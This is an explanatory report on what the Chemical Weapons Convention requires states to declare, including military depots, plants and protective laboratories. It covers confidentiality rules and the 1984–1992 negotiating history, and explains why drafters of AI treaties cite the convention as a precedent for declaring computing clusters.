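# Military Sites in Chemical Weapons Convention Declarations and the Precedent for State AI Computing

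## What is the Chemical Weapons Convention, and how does it check states?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires every member to declare any it holds and destroy them under international inspection. States began signing it on 13 January 1993. It entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has no end date, according to a treaty record maintained until April 2026 by NTI, a Washington organisation concerned with weapons of mass destruction. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the treaty. Armies have been the main owners of chemical weapons, so a ban that exempted military sites would have achieved little. The duty to declare therefore applies to military sites as well as civilian ones, a feature that has recently interested people who draft treaties on artificial intelligence (AI).

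### The ban and its members

A state bound by the treaty (a State Party) promises never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, even in retaliation. It also promises not to prepare its forces to use them and not to help anyone else do any of these things. It must destroy any stocks it already has, and it must either destroy the plants that made them or, with the OPCW's approval, convert them to peaceful use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of poison gas in war but let states own it, and many of them reserved the right to use it in retaliation.

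The treaty has 193 States Parties. Four states remain outside it. Israel has signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. The OPCW named the same four in a 2024 background paper for a UN conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) reprints. None of the four has to submit a declaration to the OPCW, and the treaty gives inspectors no right to enter their territory.

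### Purpose as well as substance

The negotiators defined a chemical weapon mainly by what someone intends to do with it, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. A ban on a fixed list of poisons would have gone out of date as soon as a chemist found a new agent, and it would have outlawed substances that ordinary factories use by the tonne. According to The Trench, a specialist blog on chemical and biological disarmament, the treaty prohibits purposes rather than chemicals, so it covers agents that nobody has invented yet.

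OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* divides the definition of a chemical weapon into three parts. The first is toxic chemicals and their precursors, which are the ingredients used to make them. The second is munitions and devices, such as shells, bombs or spray tanks, specifically designed to cause harm by releasing those chemicals. The third is equipment specifically designed for use directly with such munitions. Each component counts as a chemical weapon separately, so a state cannot escape the definition by keeping the toxic chemicals in one depot and the empty shells in another.

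Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose the treaty allows. The treaty lists the allowed purposes, which include industry, farming, medicine and research; protection against chemical attack; law enforcement; and military uses that do not depend on poisoning people. An army may therefore lawfully hold toxic chemicals, such as a small amount of nerve agent for testing gas masks, so their presence on a military base does not by itself prove a violation.

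Chlorine is the standard example of a chemical with both peaceful and military uses. It disinfects drinking water and is used to make plastics, and no one needs the OPCW's permission to own a tank of it. The same gas is a chemical weapon when loaded into an artillery shell. It attacks the lungs, which fill with fluid until the victim in effect drowns. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes chlorine as a chemical in very wide industrial use that has also been used as a weapon in recent years.

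Because intentions are hard to inspect, the treaty also requires the type and quantity of a chemical to fit the peaceful purpose its owner claims for it. The OPCW calls this rule the principle of consistency. A waterworks with a month's supply of chlorine would easily pass, but a small research laboratory with several hundred tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient would have to justify holding that much. Inspectors can test a claimed purpose against physical evidence such as tanks, records and production capacity.

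The criterion applies even to tear gas, which police may use against rioters but soldiers may not use as a method of warfare. States need only tell the OPCW which types of riot control agent they hold.

Inspectors still need to know where to look first, and for that the treaty does have lists. An annex sorts certain chemicals into three schedules, mainly by the danger they pose and by how much peaceful use they have:

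| Schedule | What belongs there | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warfare agents and their closest ingredients, with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, sulfur mustard, ricin |
| 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk, which industry does not make in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of sulfur mustard |
| 3 | Chemicals that could serve as weapons or ingredients, which industry may make in large quantities | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide |

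The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* gives several grounds for including a chemical in Schedule 1. The chemical may have a structure close to that of an agent already on the schedule and be expected to behave similarly, be lethal or incapacitating enough to serve as a weapon, or be the ingredient for the last step in making a Schedule 1 agent. The schedules help to decide which chemical plants a state must report and how closely the OPCW watches them, though a state must also report plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals above set quantities. The ban also covers weapons that use unscheduled chemicals, so a chlorine shell is as illegal as a sarin shell even though chlorine is on none of the three schedules.

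### Who decides what

The OPCW has three organs. The highest is the Conference of the States Parties, which includes all 193 members. It meets every year, adopts the budget and elects the Executive Council. The Council has 41 members, who serve for two years, and it governs between sessions. It supervises the staff, considers doubts about whether states are complying, and prepares decisions for the Conference. Delegates were due to fill 21 of the Council's seats at the session that opened on 23 November 2026, according to *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. The Council needs a two-thirds majority of all its members to make a decision of substance, and no state has a veto.

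The Technical Secretariat is the staff, including the inspectors. The Conference appoints its head, the Director-General, on the Council's recommendation. Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat, took over the post in July 2026. The Secretariat examines declarations, sends inspectors and reports what they find. The Council and the Conference, which are made up of governments, judge whether a state has broken the treaty and decide what to do next.

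Each State Party also needs a National Authority, an office that gathers the information for its declarations and receives the inspectors. Britain's is in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, and the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires a minister to report to Parliament every year on how the act has worked. The department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* covers declarations, inspections and licensing.

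All this depends on members paying their dues, and in 2026 many paid late. Dallafior told the Conference in November that about €20 million, roughly a quarter of the year's budget, had not arrived, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1 due to lack* (2026). She said she had asked every division of the Secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December. It is unclear from the remarks TASS quoted whether the pause includes inspections.

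### Three ways of checking

Most of the OPCW's checking is routine inspection. A state declares what it has and where, and inspectors visit the site to check the declaration. At a weapons depot or destruction plant, they count munitions and watch the destruction. At a former production facility, they confirm that the owner has demolished it or converted it to peaceful use, and they keep returning to some of the converted facilities. At a commercial chemical plant, they check that its activities match what the state reported and that it is not also making a Schedule 1 agent.

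By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 3,518 inspections related to chemical weapons, not counting those of ordinary industry, according to an overview published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026). Thirteen states had destroyed 74 production facilities, and five had converted another 23. The OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons*, written for a 2026 UN report on terrorism, describes regular on-site verification at military and industrial facilities around the world.

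Routine inspections, however, cover only the sites that governments declare. If a government leaves a plant out of its declaration, inspectors will never make a routine visit there, and 3,518 visits to declared sites reveal little about undeclared ones.

Challenge inspections are meant to close that gap. Any State Party that suspects another of cheating may ask the OPCW to inspect a site on the other's territory at short notice, including undeclared and military sites. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sums up the principle as "any time, anywhere", with no right of refusal. In practice, access would be somewhat more limited, because rules known as managed access let the inspected state shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states might check one another's compliance with an AI treaty, notes that the CWC authorises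 challenge inspections but that none has ever taken place. The threat of one may still have deterred some states from cheating, but there is no inspection record from which to judge.

An investigation of alleged use begins when a State Party reports a chemical weapons attack. The Secretariat can then send a team to take samples from the ground and from munition fragments, examine casualties and interview witnesses. The team first tries to establish whether a toxic chemical was used as a weapon. Identifying who used it is a separate and politically much harder task.

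Two cases before the Conference in November 2026 show how such allegations reach the OPCW. Ukraine had just published a national report concluding that Russian forces were using riot control agents on the battlefield. Russia has denied such accusations. The British government endorsed the report in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. It said the Technical Secretariat had found that the report's methodology met the Secretariat's own standards, and it called for the OPCW to identify those responsible. In the same statement, Britain pressed Sudan to investigate reports of chemical weapons use on Sudanese territory and to share the full findings. In both cases the government that investigates first has a stake in the result, which is why Britain also wanted independent OPCW findings on Ukraine.

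An investigation of this kind can prove a violation even if no one has found the depot the weapon came from, but it happens after people have been hurt. For earlier warning, the treaty relies on declarations, routine inspections of declared sites, and the unused power to inspect other sites.

### Why drafters of AI treaties look to it

Several groups that want governments to limit AI development have taken the CWC as one of their models, because their schemes also begin with states declaring what they have. Training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips, and these groups want each state to report where its large computing clusters are, including any that belong to armed forces or intelligence agencies. A computing cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one task. Its size is measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity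 of one Nvidia H100 chip. The computation used to train a system is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this total from FLOPS, a speed in operations per second. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would have states declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices. Their draft requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP and forbids those above 10²⁴ FLOP. They estimate that 16 H100-equivalents would take about a week to reach the first limit and two years to reach the second. They cite the CWC's production facilities among their precedents for declaring and inspecting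 clusters. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspections become much more difficult where an AI data centre is inside a military installation and visitors might learn other secrets.

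## What must a state declare, and do military sites count?

Under Article III of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must declare its chemical weapons, the plants that made them and the places where it developed them, including those that belong to its armed forces. It must do so within 30 days of the treaty entering into force for it. Article VI adds yearly declarations about toxic chemicals that a state may lawfully keep, and Article X adds a yearly report on its defences against chemical attack. Routine inspections reach only declared sites, so the wording of these articles largely determines what inspectors can see.

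### Weapons, plants and laboratories

The OPCW's *Article III* first requires a state to declare whether it owns or possesses any chemical weapons, or whether there are any in a place under its jurisdiction or control. If so, it must give their precise location, total quantity and a detailed inventory. It must also list the chemical weapons it has sent to or received from other countries since the start of 1946, and submit a general plan for destroying what it has.

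The treaty's Verification Annex, as published by the OPCW, requires the state to give each storage depot's name and geographical coordinates, with a site diagram that marks the boundary and the bunkers. For filled munitions, the state must list the type, the calibre, the number of items and the nominal weight of chemical in each. It must also list empty shells and rockets designed for chemical use, with the chemical they were meant to carry. Much of this information would help a foreign air force plan to bomb the depot.

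By the time it submits the declaration, the state must also have secured its depots and stopped moving weapons out of them, except for destruction. Inspectors then come promptly to count the stock, and they may seal it so that nobody can remove anything unnoticed during the count. The state has to report a past transfer only if it exceeded one tonne of a chemical in a year. For transfers before 1970, it may submit whatever records survive, with an explanation of the gaps.

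A state must also declare old and abandoned chemical weapons. Old chemical weapons are those made before 1925, and those made between 1925 and 1946 that have decayed too far to use. Abandoned chemical weapons are those that a state left on another country's territory after 1 January 1925 without that country's consent. Both the state that left them and the state where they now lie must declare them. For both old and abandoned weapons, the treaty requires "all available information" rather than a full inventory, which is sensible because the shells may have been in the ground for eighty years.

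The duty to declare goes back further for production facilities than for weapons. A state must declare every production facility it has or has had at any time since 1 January 1946. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the American government's commentary on the treaty, notes that this includes plants that no longer exist. The drafters chose 1946 because they expected states to have poorer records of earlier plants, and because the weapons those plants made caused less concern.

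The definition of a production facility is narrower than the everyday meaning. It covers the equipment for the last stage of making a Schedule 1 chemical, the equipment for filling munitions, and the buildings that house either. It also covers equipment for making any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year. It does not cover the surrounding offices, power station and raw-material stores. A plant that can make less than one tonne of these chemicals a year falls outside the definition. So does a factory that makes such a chemical only as an unavoidable by-product, if the by-product is no more than 3 per cent of its output and the OPCW can inspect the factory under other rules.

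A state that declares a production facility must say how it will close the facility and submit a general plan for destroying it. According to the American commentary, the state must submit the destruction plan even if it hopes to convert the plant to peaceful use, since the Conference of the States Parties may refuse permission. The state must also report any production equipment it has transferred or received since 1946.

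Article III also covers places where a state developed chemical weapons without making them in quantity, including laboratories and test and evaluation sites. The state must declare the precise location, nature and general scope of work of each site that it designed, built or used "primarily" for developing chemical weapons. According to the American commentary, "primarily" is meant to exclude places with a marginal connection, such as a wind tunnel that tested bombs meant to carry chemicals. The word also leaves a state some room for judgement, because the treaty sets no percentage. A proving ground that spent a fifth of its time on chemical shells would arguably fall outside the clause. Article III requires a plan for destroying weapons and production plants, but not development sites.

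Finally, the state must declare each chemical it holds for riot control, such as tear gas, by name, structural formula and registry number, and report any change within 30 days. It does not have to say how much it holds or where. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), a non-binding guide for the officials who prepare declarations, includes a form for this with a column for the chemical's common military name.

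A state may leave chemical weapons out of its initial declaration because it does not know about them. If it discovers them later, Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires it to report, secure and destroy them. The treaty does not excuse a government for leaving out weapons it knew about.

### Whose weapons, and where

Article III requires a state to declare the chemical weapons and production plants that it "owns or possesses", and those located in any place under its jurisdiction or control. It does not mention armies, companies or intelligence services. An army's chemical shells count because the state owns them, while a private company's count because they are on the state's territory, even if no official has ever entered the building.

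The location half of the test replaced a looser formula in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which applied the words "jurisdiction or control" to the weapons themselves. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's commentary, the chemical negotiators found this hard to apply. For instance, they could not agree whether a state "controls" an agent developed by a company it partly owns in another member's territory. International law is clearer about who controls a place, so the drafters applied the words to places instead.

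The United States interprets places under a state's jurisdiction to include the state's territory and the ships and aircraft that fly its flag, and places under its control to include its military bases abroad and any territory it occupies. This interpretation gives the following results for some typical sites.

| Site | What brings it under the duty | Who must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Army depot at home | Ownership, possession and location | The state whose army it is |
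| Privately owned weapons plant | Location, whoever the owner is | The state where the plant stands |
| Weapons on a military base abroad | Ownership, and control of the base | The state that runs the base, in full; the host state as far as it can |
| State-owned weapons in a warehouse abroad | Ownership | The owner, and the state where the warehouse stands |

Foreign bases needed a separate rule because the host government may have no right to look inside. If another state owns and possesses the weapons and controls the site, the host must still report them and try to arrange a full declaration with that state. If it cannot get the details, it must explain why. If the state that runs the base is a treaty member, it has no such exemption and must declare the weapons' exact location and full inventory. If it is not a member, the OPCW may receive only the host's partial report. The host must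 then make every effort to have the weapons removed from its territory within a year.

This commentary is one government's view and does not bind the others, but the treaty's wording leaves little to interpret about depots and plants on a state's own territory. Occupied territory leaves more room for dispute, because an occupying power may deny that it is one. Under the test, a state cannot excuse an undeclared stock by saying that one part of its government kept it secret from another. The duty to declare falls on the state as a whole, so a stock held by an intelligence service counts in the same way as one held by the army.

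### Chemicals that armies may lawfully keep

Article VI covers the small amounts of nerve or blister agent that armies keep for testing masks and detectors. It opens by requiring each state to ensure that nobody within its jurisdiction uses toxic chemicals for a forbidden purpose (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*). States must also declare the relevant chemicals and facilities, again within 30 days, and make further declarations every year, according to the copy of the article held by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

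The treaty limits how much of the most dangerous chemicals, those on Schedule 1, a state may have and how many places may make them. A state may never hold more than one tonne in total for permitted purposes, or acquire more than one tonne in a year from all sources, including withdrawals from old weapons stocks. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* divides production as follows.

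| Where production takes place | Permitted purposes | Yearly limit | Must the state declare it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective | 1 tonne, within the national total | Yes |
| One further facility | Protective only | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Over 100 g and up to 10 kg each | Yes |
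| Small laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Under 100 g each | No |

The exemption for small laboratories expressly excludes protective work, which is often done for the armed forces, so on this point the treaty is stricter with military work than with civilian work. A university that makes 50 grams of a nerve agent for medical research does not have to declare its laboratory. A defence laboratory that makes the same amount to test gas masks needs its government's approval, and the state must declare it and identify it specifically as the protective facility.

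The convention also limits the equipment at the single small-scale facility, so that a state cannot easily turn the facility into a weapons plant. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and all vessels larger than 5 litres may together hold no more than 500 litres. The production lines may not be set up to run continuously.

The state must give the OPCW the location and a detailed technical description of each facility covered by the duty. For a new facility, it must do so at least 180 days before work begins. Each year, it must report which chemicals were made at the facility in the past year, which are expected to be made in the next, and the quantities of each. It must also allow regular inspections and monitoring instruments at the facility.

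These rules apply to production, so a military laboratory that only uses nerve agent from the small-scale facility does not have to submit a technical description of itself. This gap is only partial, because the laboratory should appear in the small-scale facility's yearly declaration as the recipient of a shipment with a stated purpose.

The duty to declare expands when member states add chemicals to the Convention's schedules. In 2019 they agreed to add three families of chemicals and one further chemical to Schedule 1, effective June 2020. The OPCW (2020) advised its members that the existing declaration rules would apply to the new chemicals. A defence laboratory already working on one of them could therefore have become subject to the duty to declare without changing its work.

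### The yearly report on protective programmes

Article X(4) requires each state to inform the OPCW every year about its national programme for protection against chemical weapons. This requirement is much lighter than the declaration requirements in Articles III and VI. The stated aim of Article X(4) is transparency about defensive work, which an outsider could otherwise mistake for preparation to attack. Article X also protects a state's right to research, develop and use means of protection.

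The Conference set the form for the report in the OPCW's *Submission of Information Regarding National Programmes Related to Protective Purposes* (2004). Most of the form is yes-or-no questions. A government must say whether it has military units whose main functions include protection against chemical weapons and, if so, briefly state their tasks. It must say whether its forces train with real agents or harmless substitutes. It also ticks boxes for research in eight fields, including protective clothing, detection and medical treatment. The form does not require a laboratory's address or the amount of agent it holds.

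The Conference's decision allows 120 days after the end of the year for the report. The introduction to the OPCW's handbook gives 90 days, but a few pages later the handbook reproduces a draft of the decision that gives 120. The handbook is not binding, so the Conference's figure should prevail.

States also kept more control over this information. The 2004 decision preserves their right to protect sensitive details of protective programmes and to classify the details they do submit. The Technical Secretariat passes the reports to other members on request and runs an electronic databank whose unclassified contents are open to all its users. If a state sends its report in protected form, the databank shows only that the report has arrived and whether the state has declared a programme. An Article VI declaration, where one exists, usually gives more detail about what a particular army laboratory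 does.

### What a state may leave out

The general purpose criterion exempts much ordinary military activity from declaration. Armed forces use toxic substances as fuels, lubricants and cleaning agents, but none of these uses depends on poisoning anyone, so Article III does not require a state to declare the tanks that hold them. The same applies to weapons that can deliver chemicals but have other uses. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's commentary, an artillery piece that can fire both ordinary and chemical shells is not a chemical weapon, and neither is a dual-use smoke munition that was not designed to harm people with toxic chemicals.

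States also do not have to declare chemicals for law enforcement, except that they must name their riot control agents. The principle of consistency still applies to these chemicals. For example, according to the commentary, no government could justify using nerve gas to catch escaped prisoners.

The remaining exclusion does cover real chemical weapons, many of them military. A state may choose not to apply Article III to weapons that it buried on its territory before 1 January 1977, as long as they remain buried, or to weapons dumped at sea before 1 January 1985. NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, a guide from India's National Authority, notes that later burials and dumpings are declarable.

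According to the American commentary, the negotiators excluded these weapons because recovering them is dangerous and expensive, and because they thought weapons left in the ground or on the seabed posed less of a threat to the treaty's aims. They based the cut-off dates partly on the most recent burials and dumpings that the negotiating states had admitted to. They also wanted to stop governments from burying their stocks shortly before the treaty took effect and then claiming the exclusion.

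The exclusion for buried weapons leaves a gap in the rule that everything must be declared. A state may lawfully decide on its own not to declare a burial pit from 1960 on one of its army's ranges. But if anyone digs the weapons up, they no longer "remain buried" and the state must declare them. The exclusion also covers only a state's own territory, so on its wording a government cannot use it to avoid declaring weapons that its forces buried in another country.

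### Is there a security exception?

Nothing in Article III, or in the detailed rules on declaring weapons stocks and Schedule 1 facilities, lets a state omit a site on grounds of national security. The exclusion for buried and dumped weapons depends on when and where the weapons were buried or dumped, and the allowance for foreign bases depends on what the host government can find out. A government cannot qualify for either by asserting that a site is secret.

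The provision closest to an exception is in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex). It lets states take the measures they consider necessary to protect confidentiality, but only if they meet their obligations to demonstrate compliance. Submitting declarations is one of those obligations, so the provision doesn't give states a right to withhold them. The annex also opens by applying its protections to "both civil and military activities and facilities", which would make little sense if states could leave military sites out of their declarations.

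Some states have national laws that let them refuse certain inspections. These powers concern inspectors' access, and a domestic law cannot release a state from its treaty duty to declare.

Governments often join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a particular rule for that state. Article XXII of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to the treaty's articles, so a state cannot join on the condition that Article III will not apply to its air bases. Reservations to the annexes are forbidden only if they are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A state could conceivably enter a reservation about a procedural detail in an annex. A reservation that exempted military depots from the reporting rules would fail that test, and it would not remove the duty in Article III.

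A state that cannot accept these terms may withdraw under Article XVI if it decides that extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state judges this for itself. It must give 90 days' notice to the other members, the OPCW's Executive Council, the UN Secretary-General as the treaty's depositary, and the UN Security Council, and it must describe the events behind its decision. Leaving does not release it from other rules of international law, including the Geneva Protocol's ban on using poison gas in war.

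The treaty thus allows for security concerns, but a state that acts on them by withdrawing must leave the treaty entirely; it cannot withdraw just one depot. Withdrawal is deliberately unattractive, because giving notice would alert every rival that the state may be hiding something or planning to build something new.

### Who reads a declaration

The Confidentiality Annex forbids the OPCW to publish information it obtains under the treaty, including states' declarations, with narrow exceptions. The OPCW may release general information on how the treaty is working, under decisions of the Conference or the Council, and it may release anything else if the state concerned expressly agrees.

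Other governments do receive declarations, however. The annex lists the initial and annual declarations under Articles III to VI among the data that the Technical Secretariat must routinely provide to States Parties, so that each can be confident the others are complying. The United States and Russia are both members, so each is entitled to the other's declarations. This is probably the hardest part of the convention for a defence ministry to accept, because it can keep the locations of its depots from the public but cannot count on keeping them from the foreign forces most likely to attack them.

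A state decides how sensitive its own information is. The Director-General may also treat information as confidential if its disclosure could damage the state or the working of the treaty. The OPCW's handbook gives three levels, rising from Restricted to Protected to Highly Protected. The level depends on how much harm disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give to someone else, such as a rival state or firm. An official can classify a whole declaration or, on some forms, only particular entries. The Secretariat does not release even unclassified information to the public without the state's consent.

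A document's classification level affects how people handle it. A state must deliver classified papers to the OPCW by hand, through its accredited representative, or send them through a secure electronic system. It may not use ordinary email, post or couriers. Delegates collect classified documents about verification by appointment, in front of two staff members. Governments that receive classified papers must protect them under their own equivalent classification.

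Secretariat staff may see the information only if they need it for their work. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The OPCW must give a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing a new employee to see confidential information about activities there. The Secretariat also stores data in a form that does not directly identify the facility, as far as effective inspection allows.

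A leak would still leave the injured state with limited remedies, because the OPCW is not liable for what its staff disclose and a bunker's coordinates cannot be made secret again. According to the OPCW's text of the annex, the Director-General must investigate a suspected breach and punish any staff responsible, and in serious cases may waive their immunity from prosecution. A special commission deals with breaches that involve both a state and the OPCW.

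Confidentiality makes it easier for a government to declare a military site, but it also prevents journalists and independent researchers from checking the declaration against other sources. That leaves the Secretariat and governments with their own intelligence services to look for omissions.

### An invented example

Suppose the treaty enters into force for a country called Norvia on 1 March. Its defence ministry has a depot, a weapons plant that closed long ago and a working protective laboratory. Norvia must submit its initial declarations on all three by 31 March.

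The depot holds 4,000 artillery shells of 155 mm calibre, each filled with 5 kg of sulfur mustard, and 500 empty rocket warheads designed for the same agent. Norvia must declare 20 tonnes of mustard (4,000 × 5 kg), list the shells and the warheads separately, and supply the depot's coordinates and a plan of its bunkers. After the declaration, the shells may leave the depot only for destruction. Norvia does not list the trucks and guns that would have carried and fired the shells, because they are ordinary military equipment.

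The plant made mustard agent from 1958 to 1970. The ministry sold the land in 1992 to a fertiliser company, which demolished the production building but kept the hall where workers had filled the shells. Norvia must declare both buildings, even though the first is gone and a private firm now stores sacks in the second. It must also explain how it will close and then destroy the hall, even if it plans to ask for permission to convert it. The site's old canteen and boiler house are not part of the production facility.

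The laboratory makes 2 kg of sarin a year to test filters for gas masks. At that scale, Norvia can run it as the one protective facility allowed outside a single small-scale facility. Norvia must declare the laboratory's name, location and protective purpose, and describe its equipment. It then has until 28 August, 180 days after joining, to conclude an agreement with the OPCW on how inspections there will work. If the laboratory's main task in the 1960s was to develop chemical weapons, Norvia must also include it in the Article III declaration. Norvia will report each spring on the past year's production and, separately, on its protective programme, and will declare each autumn what it expects the laboratory to make the following year.

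While preparing Norvia's declaration, an official finds a record of 60 damaged mustard shells that soldiers buried on a training range in 1963. Norvia may leave them out, but if builders dig them up ten years later, it will have to report them.

The defence minister then objects that the neighbouring country, also a member of the treaty, has bombers within range of the depot. Norvia can mark the declaration Highly Protected, which obliges the neighbour to guard the document, but the neighbour would still receive it. Norvia cannot submit the declaration without the depot's coordinates. If the minister still refuses to give them, the government must overrule him, break the treaty or give notice that it is leaving. Norvia would remain a member during the 90 days of notice, and the declaration would still be due.

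## Why did the negotiators include military sites?

The negotiators included military sites because armies were the main owners of chemical weapons and could easily have hidden some in an ordinary ammunition depot. Agreeing on the terms took years. Until 1986 the Soviet Union and its allies wanted to keep the location of each chemical depot secret until just before destruction began. They also wanted states to be able to refuse inspections of suspected sites. Western governments opposed both positions.

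The negotiators met in the Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva that had 39 members when the talks ended. By the end of 1987, they had almost completed a bargain over what states must declare, but a second bargain, over how much access inspectors would have, remained open until 1992.

Disputes over verification had held up a chemical weapons treaty since the early 1970s. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) recounts that the United States and Britain argued for banning biological weapons first, because they thought those weapons had so little military value that a state would gain little by cheating. They considered chemical weapons more useful and insisted on stricter checks for them. Bernauer is sceptical of this argument, since armed forces that valued chemical weapons also had a reason to keep them. The Soviet Union made a partial concession in 1982, when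 it accepted routine inspection of the destruction of stocks, but this applied only to weapons a state had already declared.

### The American draft of 1984

On 18 April 1984, US Vice President George Bush presented a complete draft treaty (CD/500) to the Conference on Disarmament. According to the conference's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), he told delegates that states needed to know four things: that all declared stocks were gone, that all declared production facilities were gone, that there were no undeclared stocks, and that there were no undeclared facilities. Inspections of declared sites could confirm only the first two.

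Bush argued that close inspection was necessary. Chemical munitions look almost identical to ordinary ones, and the plants that make chemical agents resemble commercial plants, so satellites were of limited help.

Bush's solution was an "open invitation", under which each member would open "all of its military or government-owned or government-controlled facilities" to international inspection. The notice was 48 hours in Bernauer's account, though a Soviet account gives 24. He acknowledged that every government has secrets and that this openness would have drawbacks, which he said the United States was willing to accept.

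However, the draft set different inspection rules for government and private sites. According to Bernauer, Article X provided for inspections of military and other government facilities that a state could not refuse. Article XI covered every facility, including private ones, but let the state refuse. A state could therefore refuse an inspection of any site that its government did not own or control.

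The convention's drafters treated government and private sites differently because the Fourth Amendment to the American constitution forbids unreasonable searches. They thought it reasonable to search a government's own premises, so military sites posed little difficulty under American law. They left room for private owners to refuse a search that lacked good cause.

The American draft also limited "anytime, anywhere" inspections by allowing only a five-member panel to start a compulsory one. The United States and the Soviet Union would each have a seat, alongside one more Western state, one more socialist state and one neutral or non-aligned state. Delegations from every political group objected, arguing that any treaty member should be able to start an inspection. They also feared that the non-aligned panel member would often have the deciding vote.

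### Public and private industry

*To Ban Chemical Weapons*, a 1984 Soviet polemic hosted by the Marxists Internet Archive, objected that compulsory inspection would cover all industry in a socialist country, where the state owned the factories, but would exempt most American factories because they were privately owned. It added that non-aligned and Western countries that had nationalised part of their industry would face the same problem. A journalist raised the point with a State Department spokesman the day after Bush's speech and, according to the polemic, got no coherent answer.

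The polemic also complained that inspectors would see depots for other armaments and plants that made explosives or rocket propellant. It accused Washington of designing the draft to fail so that Congress would pay for new chemical weapons. Bush had told the conference that the United States was preparing for possible production if there was no ban, but this does not prove that he wanted the talks to collapse. The polemic exaggerated when it said that private plants would escape control, because Article XI covered them. Its central complaint was still fair, because an American fertiliser works could have refused an inspection that a Soviet one would have had to accept.

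The United States amended the draft in April 1986 to extend compulsory inspection to any facility, private or public, that supplied goods or services to a government. This included private arms manufacturers but not pesticide companies with no government customers. The Soviet Union wanted every private installation included, even the foreign plants of American multinationals, and Soviet diplomats were still arguing for this in 1989.

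The final treaty dropped site ownership as a test for challenge inspections. It thus adopted the Soviet position, although the Soviet Union had dissolved by the time the conference finished. The constitutional difficulty then had to be addressed in the American law that implements the treaty.

### The bargain over declarations

In 1984 and 1985 the Western states wanted each member to declare the location of its chemical stocks within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force. The socialist states and a few others wanted members to declare the locations only just before destroying the stocks. On 15 January 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, announced that his country would accept the 30-day deadline for stocks. The Soviet Union also promised a timely declaration of its production facilities. By the end of 1987, according to Bernauer, France was the only country that officially disagreed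 with declaring the location of stocks at the outset.

In 1987 France proposed allowing any member to produce a limited "security stockpile" during the ten years set aside for destruction. Production would take place at a single plant under international inspection, but the state would keep the weapons at undeclared locations. It would destroy them in the last two years of the period. Almost every other delegation objected strongly, and France withdrew the proposal.

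The French plan amounted to a temporary national-security exemption from declaring. The negotiators considered and rejected it, which is good evidence that they deliberately left such exemptions out of the treaty. Allowing secret stocks, even small ones, would also have made cheating harder to prove. If inspectors had found an undeclared depot, its owner could have claimed it was part of the permitted reserve.

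The United States briefly considered something similar. In September 1989 its government reportedly decided to seek permission to keep producing chemical weapons after the treaty took effect. The country was replacing part of its stock with binary weapons, in which two less dangerous chemicals mix to form the agent, and the programme was behind schedule. Some officials feared having no modern chemical weapons to deter an attack during the ten years in which existing stocks were to be destroyed. Bush, by then president, reportedly offered in December to drop the idea if the Soviet Union accepted his other proposals.

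One of those proposals was to keep the last 2 per cent of American and Soviet stocks until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined. As Bernauer describes it, this reserve would not have been hidden. Bush abandoned the proposal in May 1991.

The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), which the chairman circulated on 10 August, no longer included a reserve of any kind. It required members to destroy all their usable chemical weapons within ten years of the treaty's entry into force. It also contained the test for declarations that is now in Article III.

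### The bargain over access

Inspectors' access was harder to settle. In the early 1980s the socialist states held that the host must have the final decision on any inspection of a suspected site. In 1986 Britain proposed a compromise in which the host could, in exceptional cases, protect sites important to its national security by suggesting an alternative to full access. Delegates discussed alternatives including partial access, photography, observation from outside, and samples taken around the site or by automatic equipment inside it.

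The United States did not support the British plan. It preferred managed access, which would still let inspectors into the site but allow the host to propose ways of working around sensitive equipment, documents and areas.

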